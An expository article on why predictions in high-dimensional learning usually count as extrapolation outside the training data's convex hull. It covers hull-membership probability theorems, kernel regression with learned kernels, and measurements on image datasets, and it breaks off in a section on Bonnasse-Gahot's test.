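# Extrapolation in high-dimensional learning, and deep networks as kernel regressors with learned kernels

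## What do interpolation, extrapolation and kernel regression mean?

In machine learning, interpolation is prediction for inputs that lie among the examples a model has learned from, and extrapolation is prediction for inputs that lie beyond them. Kernel regression is a family of statistical methods that predict the value at a new input by comparing it with known examples through a similarity function, the kernel. Two lines of research connect these ideas with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The first uses geometry to show that when inputs have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, a new input almost never lies among the old ones in the strict sense. The second describes a trained network as a kernel regressor whose kernel is learned during training.

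### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning starts from a training set of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each input xᵢ is a vector of d numbers and yᵢ is its label. A common example, also used in *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), is telling cats from dogs. The vector holds the pixel values of a photograph, and the label is −1 for a cat and 1 for a dog. The aim is to find a function f that gives the right label for photographs outside the training set. We measure how well f does this on a second collection of labelled examples, the test set. The usual theory assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so the test photographs are new but of the same kind as the training photographs.

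Finding f requires a loss, which measures the error of a prediction. A common loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the label. Training means searching a class of functions for one with a small average loss on the training set.

Neural networks are one such class. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, write a network as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector a by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every coordinate, so that a becomes σ(Wa + b). The most popular σ in deep learning keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer outputs the prediction. The weights and biases of all the layers are the network's parameters, θ. A single layer that takes in 3,072 numbers and puts out 1,000 has 3,073,000 parameters.

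Gradient descent is the standard way to set them. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of partial derivatives of the loss L, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The method starts from random parameters and steps repeatedly the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice, each step usually uses a small batch of training examples rather than the whole set.

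### Inside and outside the convex hull

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays within it. The convex hull of the training inputs is the smallest convex set that contains them all. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, gives an equivalent definition that is easier to calculate with. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the inputs, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. For inputs on a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest. For inputs in the plane, it is a polygon, the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins at the inputs.

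Suppose the three training inputs are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their hull is the triangle with those corners, edges included. The point (1, 1) is inside, because it equals ½(0, 0) + ¼(4, 0) + ¼(0, 4). The point (3, 3) is outside, because the only weights that sum to one and reproduce it are −½, ¾ and ¾, and the first is negative.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) traces the idea to Kolmogorov and Wiener in the 1940s, for whom extrapolation meant predicting the future of a random process and interpolation meant estimating its value between two observations. The paper extends this idea to many dimensions by counting an input as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the data, and as extrapolation otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) gives the same definition and notes that,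 surprisingly, no existing definition could be found in the machine learning literature, though others had used the words in this sense.

Some applied work treats the hull as a safety limit. *Data-driven Approach for Interpolation of Sparse Data* (2025) restricts its predictor for particle-physics measurements to the hull of the measured points because the predictor performed poorly beyond the measured range. This limit makes sense if, as *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) suggests, a model can probably work from the known points around a new point inside the hull but will likely have to extrapolate outside it.

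But a point inside the hull need not be close to any data. In the triangle, (1, 1) is about 1.41 from its nearest training input, while (−0.1, −0.1) is outside the hull but only 0.14 from the corner at the origin. The mismatch is starker with images. The pixel-by-pixel average of a training photograph of a cat and one of a truck is in the hull by definition, but it looks like a double exposure, which no ordinary test set would contain. For this reason, *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) distinguishes the hull from the scope of a model, meaning the kind of input the model is meant to handle. Parts of each can lie outside the other. For example, a new cat photograph can be outside the hull but within the scope, because it comes from the same distribution as the training photographs.

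### Three meanings of "interpolation"

Outside mathematics, to interpolate is to fill a gap between known cases. Ord's example is asking whether an emerging kind of music is mainly an interpolation between two existing genres, which doesn't involve assigning weights to the genres. Someone who says that a network "merely interpolates" its training data often means, just as loosely, that its answers are blends of things it has already seen.

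Interpolation also has a geometric meaning, which depends on whether a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, not on the labels or the model.

The third meaning concerns only the labels. In much of the theory of deep learning, a model interpolates if it reproduces every training label exactly, even when some labels are noisy or wrong. A plainer name for this is exact fitting. Belkin uses "interpolation" in this sense, and the phrase "interpolation regime" refers to it. Balestriero and colleagues warn readers not to confuse this usage with their own.

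The triangle shows that the second and third meanings are independent. Suppose the corners (0, 0) and (4, 0) have the label 0 and the corner (0, 4) has the label 1. The function f(x) = x₂/4 fits all three labels exactly. At (1, 1) it predicts 0.25, which is also the average of the labels under the hull weights ½, ¼ and ¼. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) studies simplicial interpolation, which cuts the hull into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts and predicts with this kind of weighted average of the corner labels in each. Such a predictor interpolates in both technical senses. But x₂/4 can also be evaluated at (3, 3), where it gives 0.75. The fit to the training labels is still exact, and the new input is outside the hull. Conversely, a model that predicts ⅓ everywhere fits none of the labels, but its prediction at (1, 1) is still inside the hull. Yousefzadeh and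 Mollick make the same point about regression in general, that a fitted function can be used for either kind of prediction, whether or not it passes through the data.

### Three kinds of dimension

How often new inputs fall inside the hull depends on dimension, and a dataset has more than one kind. For a circle drawn on a tabletop, the ambient dimension, the number of input coordinates, is three, because locating a point in the room takes three numbers. The intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe the data locally, is one, because the angle alone locates a point on the circle. The affine dimension, the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data, is two, because that space is the tabletop.

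The ambient dimension of an image is the number of pixel values it contains. MNIST's handwritten digits are 28 by 28 pixels, so they have 784 dimensions. CIFAR's small colour photographs have 3,072, and ImageNet's larger ones, in the usual format, have 150,528. The intrinsic dimension is much harder to know, but many researchers suppose that it is far lower, since most arrangements of pixels look like static.

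Balestriero and colleagues found that how easily the convex hull of a sample surrounds new points depends on the affine dimension of the data, so a low intrinsic dimension is not enough. They built artificial data to separate the effects of ambient, intrinsic and affine dimension. In one set, the points lie on a bent, one-dimensional curve that turns through every available direction, so the intrinsic dimension stays at one while the affine dimension grows with the ambient one. In another, the points fill a flat four-dimensional subspace of an ever larger space, so the affine dimension stays at four.

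Ord distinguishes points outside the hull that still lie in the flat space the data span from points outside that space, and coins the word hyperpolation for the second case. If the inputs lie on the first axis between 0 and 4, for example, (5, 0) is in the space they span but (2, 1) is not. An image with a white corner pixel is also a case of hyperpolation if every training image has a black one, because the training data contain no variation in that direction.

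### Kernels and the predictions they make

A kernel is a function K(x, z) that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring their similarity. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2ε²), equals 1 when the inputs are the same and falls towards 0 as the distance ‖x − z‖ grows. The width ε controls how quickly it falls.

Many kernels have a second description. A feature map φ turns an input into a new vector, often a much longer one, whose coordinates are features computed from the original. The inner product of two such vectors (multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up) is then a kernel:

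K(x, z) = ⟨φ(x), φ(z)⟩

For inputs with two coordinates, the feature map φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂) yields the kernel K(x, z) = (x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)². With x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the feature vectors are (1, 4, 2√2) and (9, 1, 3√2), and their inner product is 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. The kernel gives the same result without the feature vectors, as (3 + 2)² = 25. This saves little work with two coordinates but much more with images. The corresponding feature vector of a CIFAR photograph has about 4.7 million coordinates, while computing the kernel takes only an inner product of 3,072 terms and a squaring.

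A kernel has such a feature map exactly when it is symmetric and positive semi-definite. Positive semi-definite means that for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the double sum Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. The Gaussian kernel meets both conditions and has infinitely many features. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, derive the kernel by placing a bump-shaped feature at every point of the input space.

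Kernel ridge regression looks for a function that comes close to the training labels without being needlessly complicated. It minimises the average squared error plus λ times a penalty on the size of the function, where "size" is a measure that the kernel supplies. As Bandeira and colleagues show, the solution is always a weighted sum of kernel values to the training inputs:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with α = (G + λnI)⁻¹y

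G is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of labels, so finding the weights α only requires solving a linear system. Fitting a linear model on the features φ(x) with a penalty on large coefficients gives the same predictor. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) uses this equivalence to turn a simplified neural network into a kernel method. With a Gaussian kernel and λ = 0, the predictor fits the training labels exactly.

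The Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which Èlizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each proposed in 1964, solves nothing. It averages the training labels and lets the more similar inputs count for more:

f(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The table compares the two kernel methods with the linear function x₂/4 on the same triangle. Both methods use a Gaussian kernel of width 2, and kernel ridge regression uses λ = 0.

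| Predictor | At (1, 1), inside the hull | At (3, 3), outside the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function x₂/4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Nadaraya-Watson estimator | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Two of the three predictors fit the training labels exactly, and the third comes close. At the point inside the hull, their predictions are within 0.07 of one another. At the point outside, they range from 0.28 to 0.75, and the three labels don't determine which is right. When the data are this sparse, being inside the hull doesn't make a prediction much more reliable. Halving the kernel width to 1 changes only how similarity is measured, yet kernel ridge regression then predicts about 0.007 at both points.

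Rasmussen and Williams call similarity between inputs crucial to supervised learning. They assume that inputs close to each other tend to have similar labels, and in a kernel method the kernel decides what counts as close. If training inputs surround a new input, they at least constrain any reasonably smooth prediction. Otherwise, as is almost always the case in high dimension, the prediction depends heavily on how the model measures similarity, so it matters a great deal where that measure comes from.

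For most of the history of kernel methods, a person chose the kernel. Bandeira and colleagues describe choosing one by combining rules of thumb with trial on data: a polynomial kernel where interactions between pixels matter, a Gaussian as the general default, and a Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖), for signals with sharp edges. Each of these kernels is fixed before any labels are used. Nobody writes down a kernel for a neural network at the start, but the network also treats some inputs as similar and others as different, and gradient descent may change which ones.

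## Why does a new point in high dimension usually fall outside the training points?

A new input is inside the convex hull of the training inputs only if they surround it in every direction. On a line, one training input on each side is enough. In 100 dimensions there are far more directions to cover, and a new input is usually near the edge of the data in at least one of them, with few training inputs beyond it.

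### A proof for Gaussian data

Suppose every coordinate of every point is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of a point is a sum of d squares that average 1 each, so it is close to d. With d = 100, nearly all points are between 8 and 12 units from the centre. Almost no point falls near the centre, even though the density is highest there, because the region around it has so little volume. The inner product of two different points is a sum of d terms that average 0, and its typical size is only about 10, compared with a squared length of about 100. So the training points are nearly at right angles to the new one, and hardly any of them lie far out in its direction.

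The proof turns this into a bound. Let x be the new point and x₁, …, x_N the training points. If x is inside the hull, then x = Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ for some non-negative weights λᵢ that sum to one. Taking the inner product of both sides with x gives

‖x‖² = Σᵢ λᵢ⟨xᵢ, x⟩

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the numbers ⟨xᵢ, x⟩, and an average can't exceed its largest term, so at least one training point satisfies ⟨xᵢ, x⟩ ≥ ‖x‖². Geometrically, some training point must lie on or beyond the flat boundary that passes through x at right angles to the line from the centre to x.

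Now hold x fixed. The inner product ⟨xᵢ, x⟩ is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖x‖, so the condition requires a standard Gaussian variable Z to reach the value ‖x‖. For any t ≥ 0,

P(Z ≥ t) = e^(−t²/2) ∫₀^∞ φ(s) e^(−st) ds ≤ ½ e^(−t²/2)

where φ is the bell curve, half of whose area is to the right of zero. The chance that at least one of N training points succeeds is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), which is (N/2)e^(−‖x‖²/2). The last step is to average over x. The factor e^(−‖x‖²/2) is a product of d independent terms, one per coordinate, and each has the average 1/√2. Hence

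P(x is inside the hull) ≤ (N/2) · 2^(−d/2)

With a million training points in 100 dimensions, the bound is 500,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 4 in 10 billion. Each additional dimension divides it by about 1.41, and doubling the training set only doubles it.

The bound soon becomes useless in lower dimensions. With d = 30 and N = 50,000 it is 0.76, which rules out almost nothing, and once N reaches 65,536 it is at least 1. The bound is loose partly because it uses ½e^(−t²/2) to estimate the Gaussian tail. Using the exact tail lowers the 0.76 to about 0.15.

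The rest comes from averaging over x. The factor e^(−‖x‖²/2) is so much larger for short points that rare ones, with squared length near d/2, dominate the average. A typical new point has squared length near d, where the bound is (N/2)e^(−d/2), so it stays outside until N is around e^(d/2). This is also the true threshold. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for any small ε, the share of new Gaussian points inside the hull tends to 0 as d grows if N stays below e^((½−ε)d), and to 1 if N is above e^((½+ε)d). In 100 dimensions, e^(d/2) is about 5 × 10²¹. For a Gaussian cloud with as many coordinates as a CIFAR photograph, it is roughly 10⁶⁶⁷.

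### The exact probability, and the centre

For Gaussian data there is also an exact formula that holds for every N and d with N > d. Kabluchko and Zaporozhets (2017), in *Absorption probabilities for Gaussian polytopes and regular spherical simplices*, showed that

P(x is outside the hull) = 2(b_(d−1) + b_(d−3) + …), with b_k = C(N, k) · g_k(−1/(1+k)) · g_(N−k)(1/(1+k))

Here C(N, k) counts the ways to choose k of the N points. The function g_n(r) is the probability that n Gaussian variables are all negative when each has mean 0 and variance 1 + r and every pair has covariance r. In one dimension the formula reduces to 2/(N + 1), as it should, because a new number is outside the range of N others exactly when it is the smallest or largest of all N + 1. For three training points in the plane, the chance that a new point falls outside is about 0.91.

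The formula is most useful between the cases that the simple bound handles well and those where d is so large that only the limit matters. Its general form also covers a new point σX, where X is Gaussian and σ sets how widely the new points spread compared with the training points, with σ = 1 giving the case above. At σ = 0 the new point is the centre, and the formula becomes Wendel's classical result that the chance of the centre being outside equals the chance of fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This chance is exactly one half when N = 2d. In 100 dimensions, 150 training points almost never enclose the centre, while 250 do so more than 99.9% of the time.

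*Random polytopes in the d-dimensional cube* (Füredi, 1986) gives the same threshold for random corners of a cube. The convex hull of more than (2 + ε)d corners almost always contains the centre, and the hull of fewer than (2 − ε)d corners almost never does. So about 200 points are enough to surround the centre of a 100-dimensional cloud, while 10²¹ are too few to surround a typical point in it.

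When σ is between 0 and 1, the training data spread more widely than the new points. Repeating the proof with σX in place of X gives the bound (N/2)(1 + σ²)^(−d/2), and the threshold for a typical point falls to about e^(σ²d/2). With σ = ½ and d = 100, that is about 270,000 instead of 5 × 10²¹. Bonnet and colleagues proved an extreme version for heavy-tailed training data. If the training points spread so widely that a single coordinate typically exceeds the whole length of a new point, 3d ln d training points are enough, or about 1,400 in 100 dimensions. The Gaussian proof therefore relies heavily on the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution.

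### Cubes, balls and other shapes

The half-space argument is not specific to Gaussian data. Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid (1992), in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, define q(x) as the smallest probability of any half-space that contains x, a half-space being everything on one side of a flat boundary. Statisticians know q(x) as the Tukey depth or half-space depth of x. If no training point falls in one of these half-spaces, x is outside the hull, so

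P(x is inside the hull) ≤ N · q(x)

They also proved a converse for the cube. When x is outside the hull, a boundary through some d of the training points separates x from all the others. The number of such boundaries is limited, and each is very unlikely to separate x from the other points once N is larger than 1/q(x) by a factor of order d². Beyond that size, x is probably inside the hull. The factor of d² is negligible compared with exponential growth, so the depth of a typical new point determines how many training points it takes to enclose it.

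For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube, Dyer and colleagues found that the convex hull goes from covering almost none of the cube's volume to almost all of it at about 2.14^d points. If the training points are random corners of the cube, the threshold is only about 1.213^d. In 100 dimensions that is about 240 million of the cube's roughly 10³⁰ corners. But a corner is never a weighted average of other corners, so if the training and test points are all corners, every new test point falls outside the hull, even when the hull fills nearly the whole cube. The hull's share of the volume equals the chance that a new point falls inside it only when the data are spread evenly through the volume.

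Enclosing a new point takes far more training points in a ball than in a cube. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies just under its surface. In 100 dimensions, a uniformly distributed point has a 99.4% chance of being more than 0.95 of the radius from the centre. In a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the hyperplane through a point at distance r from the centre, perpendicular to the radius, cuts off a cap with roughly (1 − r²)^(d/2) of the volume. The training points can enclose the new point only if at least one of them lands in this cap. For a typical point 1 − r² is about 2/d, so the number of training points needed is roughly (d/2)^(d/2). *Random volumes in d-dimensional polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) recounts Pivovarov's 2007 proof that the threshold is d^(d/2), up to a small change in the exponent.

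*Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) shows that if N grows like (d/(2x))^(d/2) for a fixed number x, the share of the ball inside the hull tends to e^(−x) as d grows. In 100 dimensions, this suggests that it would take about 10⁶⁷ points to cover a tenth of the ball, 10⁹³ to cover half and 10¹³⁴ to cover nine tenths.

The table lists these thresholds. They give the growth rate but not the exact count, so the powers of ten in the last column are rough.

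| Training points | What the hull should contain | Number needed | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, or corners of a cube | The centre | 2d | 200 |
| Corners of a cube | Most of the cube's volume | 1.213^d | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Gaussian | A new Gaussian point | e^(d/2) | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Even in a simplex | A new point in the simplex | At least 1.78^d | At least 10²⁵ |
| Even in a cube | A new point in the cube | 2.14^d | 10³³ |
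| Even in a ball | A new point in the ball | d^(d/2) | 10¹⁰⁰ |

Frieze and colleagues proved that exponentially many random points are enough for their convex hull to fill most of a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. Their proof uses 300^d points in d dimensions. They did not try to improve the constant 300, and they conjecture that the right value is 1.78.

Among convex bodies of equal volume, random points cover the ball most slowly, by a theorem of Groemer that Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020) cite in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*. About d^(d/2) points are therefore enough for any convex body. Chakraborti and colleagues also proved that symmetric log-concave distributions on convex bodies require a number of points exponential in d, with a rate that depends on how peaked the density is. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of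 its density is a concave function, as it is for the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on any convex body.

More recent work extends the picture to log-concave distributions. *Sharp estimates for the Cramér transform of log-concave measures and geometric applications* (2024) describes a sharp threshold at which the probability mass captured by the hull changes from 0 to 1, and *Moments of the Cramér transform of log-concave probability measures* (2025) gives the best possible number of points that works for all of these distributions. However, *Discrete log-concavity and threshold phenomena for atomic measures* (2026) constructs discrete log-concave distributions that have no sharp threshold.

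### An error in the best-known theorem

Balestriero and colleagues, whose paper made the hull argument widely known in machine learning, rely on a theorem that differs from these results. According to their Theorem 1, the chance that a new point is inside the hull for Gaussian data tends to 1 if N > 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N < 2^(d/2)/d. They attribute the theorem to Bárány and Füredi's *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988), but Bárány and Füredi proved a result about a different distribution and a different event.

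Suppose n points are drawn at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that every point is a vertex of their convex hull, meaning that none lies inside the hull of the others, tends to 1 when n = 2^(d/2)d^(−ε) and to 0 when n = 2^(d/2)d^(3/4+ε), for every fixed ε > 0. In the second case, at least one point very likely lies inside the hull of the others, but we can infer little from this about a typical point and even less about a new one.

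It takes fewer training points for one of them to fall inside the hull of the others than for the hull to enclose a given new point. Similarly, in a group of 23 people two probably share a birthday, but it takes 253 people before someone probably shares yours. With N points there are N chances for one to be inside the hull of the others, and the first to fall inside is unusually central. In a ball of radius 1, the chance that a point is at distance about r from the centre is of order r^d, and the cap beyond it contains about (1 − r²)^(d/2) of the volume. The point can be inside the hull only if another point lies in that cap. The product of the two quantities is largest at r² = ½, where it equals 2^(−d). A given point is therefore inside the hull of the others with a probability of at most about N · 2^(−d), and the expected number of such points is at most about N² · 2^(−d). This bound reaches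 1 at N = 2^(d/2), the threshold that Bárany and Füredi found.

Even when N is around 2^(d/2), the probability that a new point falls inside the hull is tiny, since it is at most N · 2^(−d). With 10¹⁸ points in a 100-dimensional ball, some are almost certainly inside the hull of the others, but a new point has less than a one in a trillion chance of being inside. The factor 2^(d/2) also appears in the Gaussian bound, but there it results from the averaging and does not mark a threshold.

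Theorem 1 is right that the chance of a new point being inside the hull tends to 0 if N < 2^(d/2)/d, since the Gaussian bound is then below 1/(2d). The other half of the theorem is false, because a new Gaussian point stays outside until N is around e^(d/2), and a new point in a ball until N is around d^(d/2). In 100 dimensions, Theorem 1 puts the change from outside to inside at about 10¹³ training points, but the correct figures are about 5 × 10²¹ for Gaussian data and 10¹⁰⁰ for the ball. The theorem therefore understates how much data it takes to enclose new points, and correcting it strengthens the paper's conclusion that new points in high dimension are outside the hull. Later in the paper, Balestriero and colleagues quote the Kabluchko-Zaporozhets formula, which does answer their question.

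### Which dimension counts

These results all concern data that fill the space they are in. Real data may not, and Balestriero and colleagues designed their artificial datasets to test that case. In each trial, they drew a training set and one new point from the same distribution and checked whether the new point was a weighted average of the training points. They estimated the probability of this from 500,000 trials, then repeated the process with larger training sets and higher ambient dimensions.

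The first dataset was Gaussian in all d dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues needed about 10 training points in two dimensions for an even chance of enclosing the new one, and about 250 in seven. The number nearly doubles with each added dimension. It also grew with d for the one-dimensional curve, which winds around a simplex. For the flat four-dimensional data, which were also Gaussian, adding ambient dimensions did not change the number. They based their conclusion about the affine dimension on these results, and went on to find a similar effect in real images.

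Shifting, rotating or stretching all the points together leaves the weights λᵢ unchanged, so it can't move a point into or out of the hull. This explains the result for the flat data. A four-dimensional cloud in a space of 1,000 dimensions is a copy of the same cloud in four, so a new point from it is equally likely to fall inside the hull in either space.

The same fact also applies to data that are almost flat. Suppose a Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions has 99% of its variance in five directions and the rest spread thinly over the other 95. Stretching the thin directions turns it into the round cloud of the proof, so the probability that a million training points enclose a new one is still at most 4 in 10 billion. If the variance in those 95 directions were exactly zero, a million points would enclose nearly every new one. A little independent noise in every pixel therefore raises the affine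 dimension of a set of images to its ambient dimension.

The finding about the curve does not hold for every curve. A path that follows the edges of a simplex from corner to corner and back to the start also has an intrinsic dimension of one and an affine dimension of d. But each edge is on the surface of the simplex, so a new point on it is inside the hull exactly when there are training points on both sides of it along the same edge. An even chance of this takes only a few training points per edge, or about 30 in total in seven dimensions and fewer than 400 in 100 dimensions. Exponential growth with the affine dimension is a theorem for Gaussian data, but the simulations stop at seven dimensions, which is too short a range to establish it as a general law.

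New points on a curve can also fall outside the hull much more often than new points from a Gaussian cloud. On a circle, whose affine dimension is only two, a new point is outside the hull of any finite number of other points. But with 1,000 evenly spaced training points, no new point on the circle is farther from the hull than five millionths of the radius, and every new point's angle is between those of two training points. This is why *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats most predictions of deep networks as probably both extrapolation with respect to the hull and close to interpolation along the curved surface that the data occupy.

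## Do real test images fall outside, and does it affect accuracy?

Theorems about random points, such as samples from a Gaussian, can't establish where real test images lie, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values and most possible arrangements of pixels never occur. Measurements on the standard image datasets show that nearly every test image is outside the convex hull of the training images. Researchers disagree about what this means for accuracy.

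### How to test a point

Building the hull itself is impractical, because the number of its flat faces explodes as the dimension grows. *Identification of high-reliability regions of machine learning predictions in materials science* (2023) worked with hulls in only five dimensions, the most that the available software could handle. But checking a single point x doesn't require the whole hull. It only requires a search for weights that satisfy

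λᵢ ≥ 0 for all i, Σᵢ λᵢ = 1, Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ = x

These conditions are all linear in the weights, so the search is a linear programme, which software can solve with many thousands of unknowns. For a CIFAR photograph there are 50,000 unknown weights, one per training image, and 3,073 equations, one for each pixel value and one for the sum of the weights. If the weights exist, x is inside. If they don't, x lies beyond every training point in some direction w, meaning that ⟨w, x⟩ > ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ for all i. For example, if the training inputs are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), then (3, 3) is outside, because its inner product with w = (1, 1) is 6 and the largest for any training input is 4.

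Minimising ‖x − Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ‖² under the same conditions on the weights gives the nearest point of the hull, and so the distance to it. For (3, 3) the nearest point of the triangle is (2, 2), at a distance of 1.41. In 1976 Wolfe published an algorithm for finding the nearest point, which is cited in *Spherical Convex Hull Membership* (2026), a study of faster methods. The calculation is slow with 50,000 images, so Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, sped it up by solving the problem for part of the training set, then adding more images and restarting from the previous solution.

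Dropping coordinates can move a point from outside the hull to inside, but not from inside to outside. If x = Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ holds for every coordinate, it also holds for any subset of them and for any weighted sums of them. A test image that is outside the hull when only 30 pixels are used is therefore also outside when all 3,072 are used.

### Pixels and network features

Balestriero and colleagues used this kind of selection on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. In one experiment, they kept a patch at the centre of each image and enlarged it step by step. In another, they smoothed the whole image and kept a coarse grid of values. Both experiments used up to 147 values, which is 19% of an MNIST image, 5% of a CIFAR image and about 0.1% of an ImageNet image. The share of test images inside the hull fell roughly exponentially with the number of values and was negligible long before the selection approached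 the full image.

The share fell at different rates in the three datasets. Balestriero and colleagues attribute this to the affine dimension, which they estimated by counting the directions that hold 90% to 99% of the variance. This explanation is imprecise, because a direction with 1% of the variance affects hull membership as much as one with half of it. Their ImageNet training set was also 20 times as large as the other two.

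A network's layers turn an image's pixels into features, and a linear rule then separates the classes. Test images might therefore be inside the hull of the training images in feature space even if they are outside it in pixel space. To check, Balestriero and colleagues used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier whose last hidden layer produces 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 at random and measured the share of test images inside the hull. They did this for a network trained on ImageNet, the same network with random weights, and 512 random weighted sums of the pixels.

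| Dataset | Numbers selected | Random sums of pixels | Untrained ResNet-18 | Trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 83% | 94% | 95% |
| MNIST | 20 | 12% | 21% | 52% |
| MNIST | 30 | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 10 | 89% | 88% | 92% |
| CIFAR | 20 | 41% | 23% | 21% |
| CIFAR | 30 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 20 | 48% | 30% | 26% |
| ImageNet | 30 | 22% | 3% | 1% |

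With ten of the trained network's features, 90% to 95% of test images are inside. With 30, 0% to 14% are, and the share can't be higher with all 512. On CIFAR and ImageNet, more test images are inside with trained features than with random sums of pixels when ten numbers are selected, but fewer are when 20 or 30 are selected, so there is little evidence that training moves test images inside. The 14% is the MNIST result, which depends heavily on which features are selected and has a spread of 12 percentage points.

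The trained network had learned from ImageNet alone, so its features were not fitted to MNIST or CIFAR. Yousefzadeh instead used a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR. The network's last hidden layer has only 64 features. All the test images were outside the hull in those 64 features, in the 4,096 features of an earlier layer, in the pixels, and in wavelet coefficients, which describe how brightness varies at different scales and positions.

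Two-dimensional plots can hide whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the others. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. No corner of a cube is inside the hull of the others, but none of the eight plots preserved this information.

### How far outside

Test images are not very far outside the hull of the training images. Yousefzadeh measured Euclidean distances on CIFAR-10, using pixel values from 0 to 255. The hull's diameter, the largest distance between two training images, is 13,621, and the average distance between two training images is 4,838. The farthest test image is about 3,500 from the hull, or about 63 brightness levels per pixel value. Yousefzadeh and Mollick report that the distances from test images to the hull range from 1% to 27% of its diameter.

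The point in the training set's convex hull nearest to a test image is usually a blend of a few training images. For one test image, the blend used 26. Moving a test image to its nearest point visibly changes the image, mostly around the object.

Yousefzadeh also shuffled the pixel values of all the images and found that the test images were still outside the hull. The reported distances are orders of magnitude larger than for the real images, but the actual increase is much smaller. The average of the training images is in the hull, so an image's distance to the hull is at most its distance to this average. For independent points, the typical distance to the average is the typical distance between two points divided by √2, or about 3,400 here. Shuffling barely changes this figure, so a shuffled test image is at most about 3,500 from the hull, roughly as far as the farthest real one. A typical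 real image is closer by a small factor, because some training images share its layout and colours, which shuffling destroys.

Distance to the hull can also help predict an image's label. Yousefzadeh recounts earlier work with Furong Huang that represented each MNIST image by 100 wavelet coefficients and built a separate hull for each digit. The distances to the ten hulls were enough to predict the right digit for more than 98.5% of test images.

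### The hull depends on the coordinates

All of these results depend on how the data are represented. Suppose each input is a single number t, recorded as the pair (t, t²). These pairs lie on a parabola, and no point on a parabola is in the convex hull of other points on it. If (t, t²) were a weighted average of training pairs, then t would be the average of the training values tᵢ, and t² would be the average of their squares, with the same weights. The variance of the tᵢ, which is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, would then be zero, so every tᵢ with a positive weight would equal t.

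If the input is t alone, a new input is inside the convex hull of the training inputs whenever it falls between the smallest and largest training values. With 99 training inputs drawn from the same distribution, that happens 98% of the time. If the input is (t, t²), a new input is never inside, although the pair contains the same information as t and predicting a smooth function of t is just as easy.

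The same trick works in any dimension. If we add the squared length ‖x‖² to each input as an extra coordinate, every new input is outside the hull, however many training inputs there are. The Gaussian kernel does something similar. Since K(x, x) = 1, its feature vectors all lie on a unit sphere, and no point on a sphere is an average of other points on it. Kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel therefore always predicts outside the hull in its feature space, even when the input is a single number between two training values.

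The 64-feature result can't rule out interpolation in the more natural sense of having training images nearby. On a curved surface, such as a circle, every new point can be outside the convex hull of the training points and still be close to some of them. Yousefzadeh took the result as evidence against the idea that the network learns a low-dimensional surface on which test images lie among training images, but it is compatible with a curved surface of this kind.

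### Bonnasse-Gahot's test

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to find coordinates along the surface. In the motivating example, the responses of two artificial neurons trace a curve like the parabola as a single quantity changes.

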